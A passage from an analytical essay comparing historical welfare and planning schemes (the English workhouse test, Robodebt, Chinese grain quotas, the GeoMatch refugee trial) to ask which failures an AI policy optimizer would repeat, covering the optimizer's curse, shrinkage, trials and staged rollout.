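An earlier Afghan study is more encouraging. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) found phone data nearly as accurate as measures of assets or consumption for identifying the families that an anti-poverty program had selected, though the comparison covered only families with phones.

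A follow-up paper, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025), compares phone data with the methods that aid programs normally use. The researchers surveyed about 5,000 households in southern Bangladesh and checked what share of the poorest 21% each method identified. A proxy means test identified 52% of them, phone records 32% and a meeting of community members 26%. Random choice would have identified 21%. The proxy means test was close to a best case, because the researchers built it from fresh local data with no limits on which questions to use.

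The less accurate method can still help more people if it is cheap enough. Suppose a program screens 100,000 households, with surveys costing $5 per household and phone-based screening costing 50 cents. These costs are invented, but the accuracy figures are from Bangladesh. With a budget of $1 million, surveys leave $500,000 for payments, of which $260,000 reaches the poorest households. Phone screening leaves $950,000, of which $304,000 reaches them. With a budget of $10 million, the poorest households receive far more with surveys, $4.9 million compared with $3.2 million.

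Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone-based targeting would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programs. According to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, little earlier research had compared the value of better targeting with that of giving out more aid.

The Bangladesh study also shows how a disagreement about goals can look like an error. Community meetings were more likely than the phone model or the proxy means test to choose widows and widowers. The researchers had asked villagers at the meetings to identify households with the lowest socioeconomic status, but judged their choices by household consumption. If villagers chose a widow whose household consumed slightly more than the cutoff, the researchers counted her as an inclusion error, even if her neighbors knew of a good reason to help her.

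## Which failures an AI optimizer would reproduce and which it might avoid

The table compares eight schemes, from the English workhouse test to current American aid rules. The last column shows the period from the start of each scheme's harmful rule to its first major correction.

| Scheme | Objective | Proxy | Unmeasured harm | Who could object | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English workhouse test | Less spending on relief | Willingness to enter a workhouse | Needy people who refused; child deaths | Local guardians, members of Parliament | 13 years until Parliament replaced the commission |
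| Madras famine wage | Survival at the lowest cost | A pound of grain a day | Weakening of individual laborers | Medical officers, the provincial government | 16 weeks |
| Chinese grain quotas | Grain for cities, industry and export | Forecast harvest | Hunger in the villages after collection | Almost nobody safely | Under a year from the 1959 collection to systematic relief |
| Indian sterilization drive | Lower birth rate | Number of sterilizations | Coercion, deaths, lasting distrust | Almost nobody safely before the election | 9 months |
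| Tanzanian resettlement | Shared services and better farming | Residents of registered villages | Poor soil, long walks, lost planting time | Party leaders; farmers had no veto | About 8 years until repeal |
| Robodebt | Budget savings | Averaged income | False debts and the distress they caused | Government lawyers, a tribunal, the Ombudsman | Over 4 years |
| Dutch childcare allowance | Recovering money and catching fraud | Unproven costs, a risk score | Ruin of honest families | Civil servants, the ombudsman, courts | 8 years until the highest court changed course |
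| US aid rules | Fewer payment errors, more work | Payment error rate, reported hours | Eligible people who drop out | Courts, legislators, advocacy groups | 9 months in Arkansas; the SNAP penalty is still law |

In each case, the number officials watched could improve while people became worse off. A smaller relief bill, a full grain depot or a longer list of registered villages looked like progress. People inside government raised the alarm early in Madras, China, Australia and the Netherlands, so ignorance alone seldom explains the failures.

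Some schemes were far more coercive than others. Chinese villagers could not store grain or move away, Indian police rounded men up for surgery, and Tanzanian officials trucked families to new sites. An English family could refuse the workhouse, and an American can give up on food aid, although hunger limits how free either choice is. Coercion made severe harm possible, but it does not explain how long the harm lasted. India's drive ended after nine months, while elected governments in Australia and the Netherlands took four and eight years to change course.

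Good intentions did little to prevent harm. Tanzania's government wanted to bring schools and clinics to farmers, yet it settled many farmers on bad land. But harm was harder to notice when the aim was to save money, because each person who went without aid reduced spending.

The Madras wage was corrected fastest, and it was also the scheme in which an insider did the most to measure the harm. Cornish counted deaths in the camps and compared the ration with earlier diet studies. Australian officials also had figures, from the 2014 test of income averaging, but the department went ahead. Measurement helped in Madras partly because the provincial government had accepted the wage cut reluctantly and was willing to act on the evidence.

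An AI policy optimizer might read every record it can get, build the best model those records allow and make no mistakes in arithmetic. It would then avoid some of the historical failures, but it could still repeat those that did not depend on arithmetic.

### Failures it could probably avoid

China set its quotas from harvests at least two years old, even though farmers had already harvested the new crop by the time collectors arrived. An optimizer with current measurements would not need to forecast from old harvests. Regular retraining could also address slower changes, such as the loss of accuracy in Togo's phone model after about 18 months.

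GeoMatch, a Swiss system for placing refugees, shows the limits of retraining. It predicts how much of the next three years a refugee would spend in work in each of the country's 26 cantons, and recommends one canton for each family or individual. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports that its models were retrained about every three months. The recommendations still had no clear effect for people placed in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic had disrupted the job market. Because each outcome took three years to observe, even fresh training data partly described an older economy.

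An optimizer can most easily avoid stale data when the fact it needs already exists, such as the size of a harvest or the amount on a payslip. But it can also distort its own data. *Take Goodhart Seriously* points out that a system with enough influence changes the world it learns from. For example, a fraud model that sends investigators mainly to one neighborhood will collect most of its new examples of fraud there.

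Better records would also remove the need to apply averages to individuals. An optimizer with fortnightly payroll data could have calculated most Robodebt claimants' entitlements correctly. But some people don't have these records, and a model can fill the gap with a prediction. Suppose it correctly estimates that each of 1,000 claimants has a 90% chance of having been overpaid. If the agency sends all of them a debt notice, about 100 people who owe nothing will get one. However good the model is, its prediction for one person is based on what happened to similar people. The government can avoid this failure by requiring an actual record for each debt.

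Slow recalculation is the easiest of these problems to fix, since software could update a grain quota every day of the harvest. Constant changes make it hard for people to plan, however. The language-model planner in the LLM Economist did much worse when tax years were very short, because it changed taxes before workers had adapted. Faster calculation would also have made little difference in most of the eight cases. In Madras, the wage was simple to work out, but the dispute over the ration took sixteen weeks.

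### Failures it could partly avoid

The commissioners of 1834 assumed that anyone in real need would accept the workhouse. An optimizer could instead learn from how claimants have behaved. DeepMind's experiment supports this approach, because most people preferred the planner trained on imitations of real players to the one trained on selfish simulated players.

Past behavior shows only how people responded to past rules. A search for the best score often leads to a rule that few or no people have lived under, so the data on it are the most limited. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a mathematical example that fits a work test well. Suppose the benefits of a program rise steadily with its strictness until strictness reaches 99% of its maximum. Beyond that point, people give up and the benefits fall to zero.

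An analyst fits a straight line to data from the whole range. The line's typical error is under 6% of the greatest possible benefit, so the model looks excellent. Because a rising straight line cannot turn downward, the optimizer chooses maximum strictness, where the model predicts 99.5% of the greatest benefit but the actual benefit is zero. More data of the same kind would not help. A more flexible model might, if it had enough examples from the last 1% of the range.

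False reports are easier to detect than they used to be. A planner with a model like the one Meng and colleagues used to reconstruct China's harvests might have noticed that the 1958 reports were exaggerated.

A discrepancy does not show who caused it. Chinese officials could see that depots held less grain than the reports implied, but they accused farmers of hiding the rest. An optimizer might do the same if its data included real cases of hoarding and no admissions of false reporting. Local officials would also learn which figures the system could check and which they could safely inflate. AI can reduce false reporting, but the government still has to ensure that officials can report honestly without being punished.

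### Hayek's argument about local knowledge

In a 1945 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge needed to run an economy efficiently. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) quotes his statement that such knowledge is "never for the whole society 'given' to a single mind". Much of it concerns a particular time and place, such as which truck is about to make a journey half empty. Scott made a related point about farmers' practical skill. In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (Khaleej Times), the economist Daron Acemoglu concludes from this that even an all-powerful language model could not cope with knowledge that "cannot enter into statistics".

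Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that AI weakens Hayek's argument because it can record knowledge that people once carried only in their heads and can process far more information than any planning office. They give early examples from retailing. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used software at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart's head office may now know more about local demand from its sales data than a shopkeeper does.

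Their model compares local managers who own their assets with a headquarters that owns everything. Central ownership is certain to produce more if:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here N is the number of managers, and K is the number whose affairs headquarters can process. λ is how many times as much a manager's effort is worth when headquarters coordinates it with the rest. α is the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could produce alone. With 100 managers and α at 0.5, if headquarters can process 10 of them, coordination has to make effort about 15 times as valuable before central ownership is sure to win. If AI lets headquarters process all 100, that figure falls to about 1.5.

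Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge will stay local, since machines still have trouble with rare situations and unusual preferences, and that local decisions may work better in turbulent times. Goldfarb argues in his published response, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that AI could also move power away from the center. For example, AI could give a restaurant owner practical knowledge that headquarters has, such as how to forecast demand. By the same reasoning, a claimant with an AI assistant could check an agency's calculation.

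The Swiss trial is weaker evidence against Hayek than it first appears, because the procedure GeoMatch was compared with used no local knowledge. GeoMatch raised employment overall using basic facts such as a refugee's age, nationality, native language and family size, without data on education, occupation or work experience. But the other procedure chose at random among the cantons that had room, without interviewing anyone.

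An AI policy optimizer could probably collect much more local knowledge than the planners in the eight cases did. A language model could ask every household in a district about its soil and its nearest well, which Tanzania's officials had no time to do. It would be harder to give people a reason to answer honestly and the power to act on what they know. A Chinese village leader who reported a poor harvest risked punishment. A farmer in Karagwe could see that the hilltop was worse land but had no right to refuse it.

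A planning system also differs from a market in this respect, because a shopkeeper who knows what customers want can stock it without persuading headquarters. *High Modernism made our world* notes that Scott saw democracy as another source of information for the state, as well as a check on it. If people can reject a site or vote out a government, officials can learn from that choice even when nobody explains it.

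### Failures it would probably reproduce

An optimizer set to minimize government spending will look for savings, including ones that leave eligible people without help. For example, a US state that told an optimizer to reduce SNAP spending would reward it when households with complicated finances dropped out of the program. Officials have sometimes resisted such incentives, as the engineer W. H. Glenny did in Bellary when he raised laborers' pay without permission. An optimizer would resist them only if its designers gave it some other goal or limit.

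An AI optimizer might make conflicts between a program's goals easier to see. Robodebt's stated aim was to pay people correctly, but the promised savings gave officials another aim. An optimizer needs a written objective, so its designers would have to decide how much a dollar saved is worth compared with a family wrongly refused. If the government published that number, outsiders could challenge it. Designers can also add constraints. The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization* suggests strict limits on inequality, even if they significantly reduce efficiency. A state could likewise forbid any policy that reduces the number of eligible families receiving food aid.

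The software doesn't force a government to do this. Weal, in *AI in public policy*, argues that the risk depends on the question officials ask as well as on how well the tool works, and that using AI to connect people with help appears safer than using it to keep them out. Weal's example is Charles Booth's 1886–1903 survey of poverty in London. Booth labeled his lowest class "vicious, semi-criminal", which could easily have supported harsh policing. Instead, a reforming government drew on the survey when it introduced old-age pensions.

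A constraint also fails if nobody can measure what it is meant to protect. To enforce the food aid rule above, a state would have to count eligible families who had given up on getting aid, and they do not appear in its payment records. AI makes such searches easier. Almost two centuries passed before researchers found the rise in rural child deaths after 1834, but an agency that linked benefit records to death records could look for a similar rise every year.

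But someone must first suspect the harm and fund the search for it, and finding harm does not raise the score of an optimizer judged on savings. The harm may also appear in another program, as it did when India's sterilization drive reduced vaccination. In Togo, people without phones left no phone records for the model to use. Even the Swiss system, which did well by its own measure, had employment as its only objective. Swiss placement rules ignore where refugees want to live, except in narrow cases such as close family ties.

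AI could make appeals easier to file and quicker to decide. An AI assistant might have helped a Robodebt recipient find old payslips and explain why averaging was wrong. But Australia's tribunal already understood the problem, and its rulings did not stop the department from using averaging on everyone else. Amsterdam's Participation Council persuaded the designers of Smart Check to remove age from the model but could not stop the pilot. An appeal can correct a scheme only if the person who hears it can suspend the rule, and a legislature can grant that power with or without AI.

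### What gets worse with scale and speed

The number of people harmed by a faulty rule depends on how fast the system applies it:

people harmed = decisions per week × error rate × weeks until correction

Suppose an agency's staff make 500 decisions a week, a faulty rule makes 2% of them wrong, and the agency takes 100 weeks to fix the rule. The rule would harm 1,000 people. If software made 20,000 decisions a week with the same error rate, it would harm 40,000 people in that time. To limit the harm to 1,000 people, the agency would have to fix the rule in two and a half weeks, or in five weeks if the software had half the error rate. Australia and the Netherlands took years to fix their systems, so a faster system would need a very different process for handling complaints.

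Speed reduces the harm from old data and would help an agency undo a mistake once it had decided to. Failures that more calculation does not fix, such as a bad objective or no way to appeal, get worse. Wrong assumptions about behavior also become more dangerous, because the agency may apply them to everyone before it sees the first reactions.

Scale also makes mistakes harder to find. English poor law unions differed in how strictly they cut relief, and researchers later used those differences to estimate the effect on child deaths. Critics of the Madras wage could compare it with the ration in Bihar. If one system applies the same rule to a whole country, there is no comparison group. A government can use AI and still let districts choose different rules, so *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) goes too far in arguing that building autonomous systems to outperform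 people necessarily centralizes decisions, as failed planning schemes did. The government would have to want that variation, though, and it can seem unfair to people who do worse under their district's rule.

### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

An AI policy optimizer can test millions of policies in a simulation. Every policy's score contains some error, and the policy with the highest score is likely to be one whose error raised it. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimizer's curse.

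Suppose all the candidates are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. On average, the estimates are right. But the highest of n estimates is too high by about:

(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) provides the formula, which gives about 2.5 points for 100 candidates and 3.9 for 10,000. The larger search therefore raises the winner's apparent score by 1.4 points without finding a better candidate.

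The choice may still be the best one available. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the naive estimate is too optimistic even then. If all the candidates are equal, choosing any of them does no harm beyond the disappointment.

The choice itself gets worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a government has a policy it knows is worth 1 point. The optimizer compares it with untested policies that are actually worth 0 points, but whose estimates each have a standard error of 1, and picks the policy with the highest estimate.

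| Untested policies searched | How much the best of them is overrated | Chance of keeping the proven policy | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 18% | 0.18 |
| 100 | 2.5 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Although each estimate is as good as before and the optimizer compares the scores perfectly, searching through more policies makes the outcome worse, because it raises the chance that a policy that doesn't work will by luck score higher than one that does.

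The example is deliberately unfavorable, since none of the untested policies is any good. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their original paper, confirm that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. If true values typically varied by 2 points from one policy to another, with the same standard error of 1, the best-looking of 100 policies would actually be worth about 4.5 points more than average. The best-looking of 10,000 would be worth about 6.9 points more, so strong search would be well worth having. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also cautions that stronger optimization does not always make results worse.

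The effect of searching more policies also depends on how the errors are distributed. With the bell-shaped errors used here, searching 10,000 policies instead of 100 multiplies the overrating by about 1.5. If an error twice as large is only eight times as rare, the same change multiplies it by about 4.6. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that errors of this kind can make Goodhart's law much more damaging.

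Bastani and colleagues tested how misleading such estimates can be in a realistic refugee-matching problem. They built an artificial set of refugees and cities in which no assignment could raise expected employment. When they used the common method of choosing assignments with a predictive model and evaluating them with a model of the same kind, they got estimated gains of around 60%. The problem can persist even when the model is accurate and when researchers use separate data to choose and evaluate the policy, because two models of the same kind can share a bias. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions that Bastani and colleagues reviewed in *Management Science*, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation.

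The developers of refugee matching responded with another method. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) uses data on refugees in the United States whom an agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them. Three versions of this check gave gains of between 9.6 and 14.2 percentage points over a starting employment rate of 33.7%, compared with the 13.2 points the original model had predicted. These results are reassuring, but the estimates are imprecise, and two of the three are statistically compatible with no gain.

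### Shrinkage, trials and staged rollout

One remedy is to distrust high scores in proportion to their uncertainty. Shrinkage pulls each estimate toward the average for similar policies:

adjusted estimate = average + k × (estimate − average)

k = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error and τ is how much true values typically vary between policies. Noisier estimates have a smaller k, so they move further toward the average.

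Suppose untested policies have an average value of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The shrinkage factor k is then 0.2. The best-looking of 10,000 policies would have an estimated value of about 4.3, which shrinks to about 0.86. The optimizer would therefore keep the proven policy, which is worth 1.

This works only if the designer has a good idea of τ. A designer who thought that policies typically varied by 1 would use a k of 0.5 and adjust the winner to about 2.2, and the optimizer would then discard the better policy. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, by Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta (2025), proposes a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to make the results less sensitive to such assumptions. But no version of shrinkage can reveal a harm that is missing from every estimate, such as child deaths,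 because it is also missing from the average.

A randomized trial gives more direct evidence, because it tests the chosen policy on new people. In the Swiss trial, a computer randomly gave each of 2,000 refugee cases either GeoMatch's recommendation or one made without employment predictions. Neither the refugees nor the placement officers knew which kind each case had received. The two groups had identical sets of places, so GeoMatch could not succeed by sending more people to the strongest job markets. Officers could overrule any recommendation but followed 97% of them.

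Over three years, people in the comparison group worked in 22.3% of months. GeoMatch's recommendations raised that share by 2.2 percentage points, or about 10%, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 4.3 points. For people placed in 2022 and 2023, the gain was 3.9 points, although this comparison was not planned in advance.

Earlier studies had projected gains of 22–75% from matching. The smaller Swiss result does not necessarily mean that they overrated it, because the Swiss system had less information about refugees and had to obey strict quotas. Still, a government considering a similar system should give the Swiss result the most weight. Public finances gained an estimated total of about 27 francs for each franc spent on running the system, excluding development costs.

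Trials also have limits. The Swiss trial began in January 2020 and reported in September 2026, a long time to wait if a policy affects people's food. A government that tries many policies and picks the one with the best result will also overrate its choice again, unless it retests that policy. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that to predict their returns, policymakers need to know how far the selected policy's estimated effect is from its true average effect.

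Small trials can easily miss rare harms. India's sterilization drive caused about one reported death per 6,000 operations. A trial with 1,000 operations at that rate would have about an 85% chance of recording no deaths. Small trials also cannot show what happens when a policy covers everyone. A few families who move to a new village can buy food from their neighbors, but they may not be able to if the whole district moves in planting season.

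Staged rollout deals with part of this problem. A government can start in a few districts, compare them with the rest and expand only if specified harms stay below set limits. It can also restrict how far the optimizer may depart from existing policy at each stage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* supports such restraint by proving that a limited agent can do good with an imperfect proxy. But it is difficult to know how tight the limits must be, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can tell in advance where the proxy will break down.

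A slow rollout is less useful when harm appears late or is hard to reverse. Lower vaccination rates in India became visible only after the sterilization drive had ended, and Tanzanian families are still disputing land decades after resettlement. A slow rollout also helps only if officials act on the early results. Amsterdam ended Smart Check after a pilot of several months because the city could not rule out discrimination. Australia's government expanded Robodebt despite the poor response to its pilot.

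### Whether the choice of cases exaggerates the danger

All eight cases are known for serious harm or a serious risk of it, so they cannot show how often calculated schemes fail. If governments had run 800 such schemes and the other 792 had worked, these eight cases would look the same. Most formulas that pay a pension on time attract no public inquiry. Counting these cases to estimate the danger of an AI policy optimizer would therefore probably overstate it.

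This objection applies less to the evidence about causes, because much of it comes from comparisons within a case. English parishes that lost more relief had more child deaths. Indian states with more coercion had lower vaccination rates afterward. These comparisons include places where the same scheme did relatively little damage, so they can help show which features were harmful, though not how common such schemes are.

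Temple directed relief in both Bihar and Madras, and both provinces used a calculated ration. Bihar's ration was more generous, and the province had little or no recorded mortality, so calculation alone did not cause the suffering in Madras. Officials nevertheless treated Bihar as a warning about waste, because they could see the money spent more easily than the deaths prevented. An optimizer scored mainly on cost would have made the same mistake.

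Togo's phone model and the Swiss trial are more recent successes, and both limited the damage a wrong decision could do. A poor person Togo's model missed went without a new payment, which could be a serious loss in a pandemic but did not create a debt. A refugee who got a bad recommendation from GeoMatch still got a place in a canton, which the Swiss government would have assigned anyway. Robodebt, by contrast, took money from people who had already spent it, and Tanzania's officials destroyed some of the houses families might have returned to.

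These successes were also selected, and the evidence for them is uneven. Bihar's low mortality figure comes from colonial records, and registers in Madras are known to have missed many famine deaths. In Togo, researchers used another proxy for poverty to measure how well the model found poor people. Some apparent successes may be failures that nobody has examined. The English reform of 1834 worked by its own accounts, because spending on relief fell sharply where it had been high.
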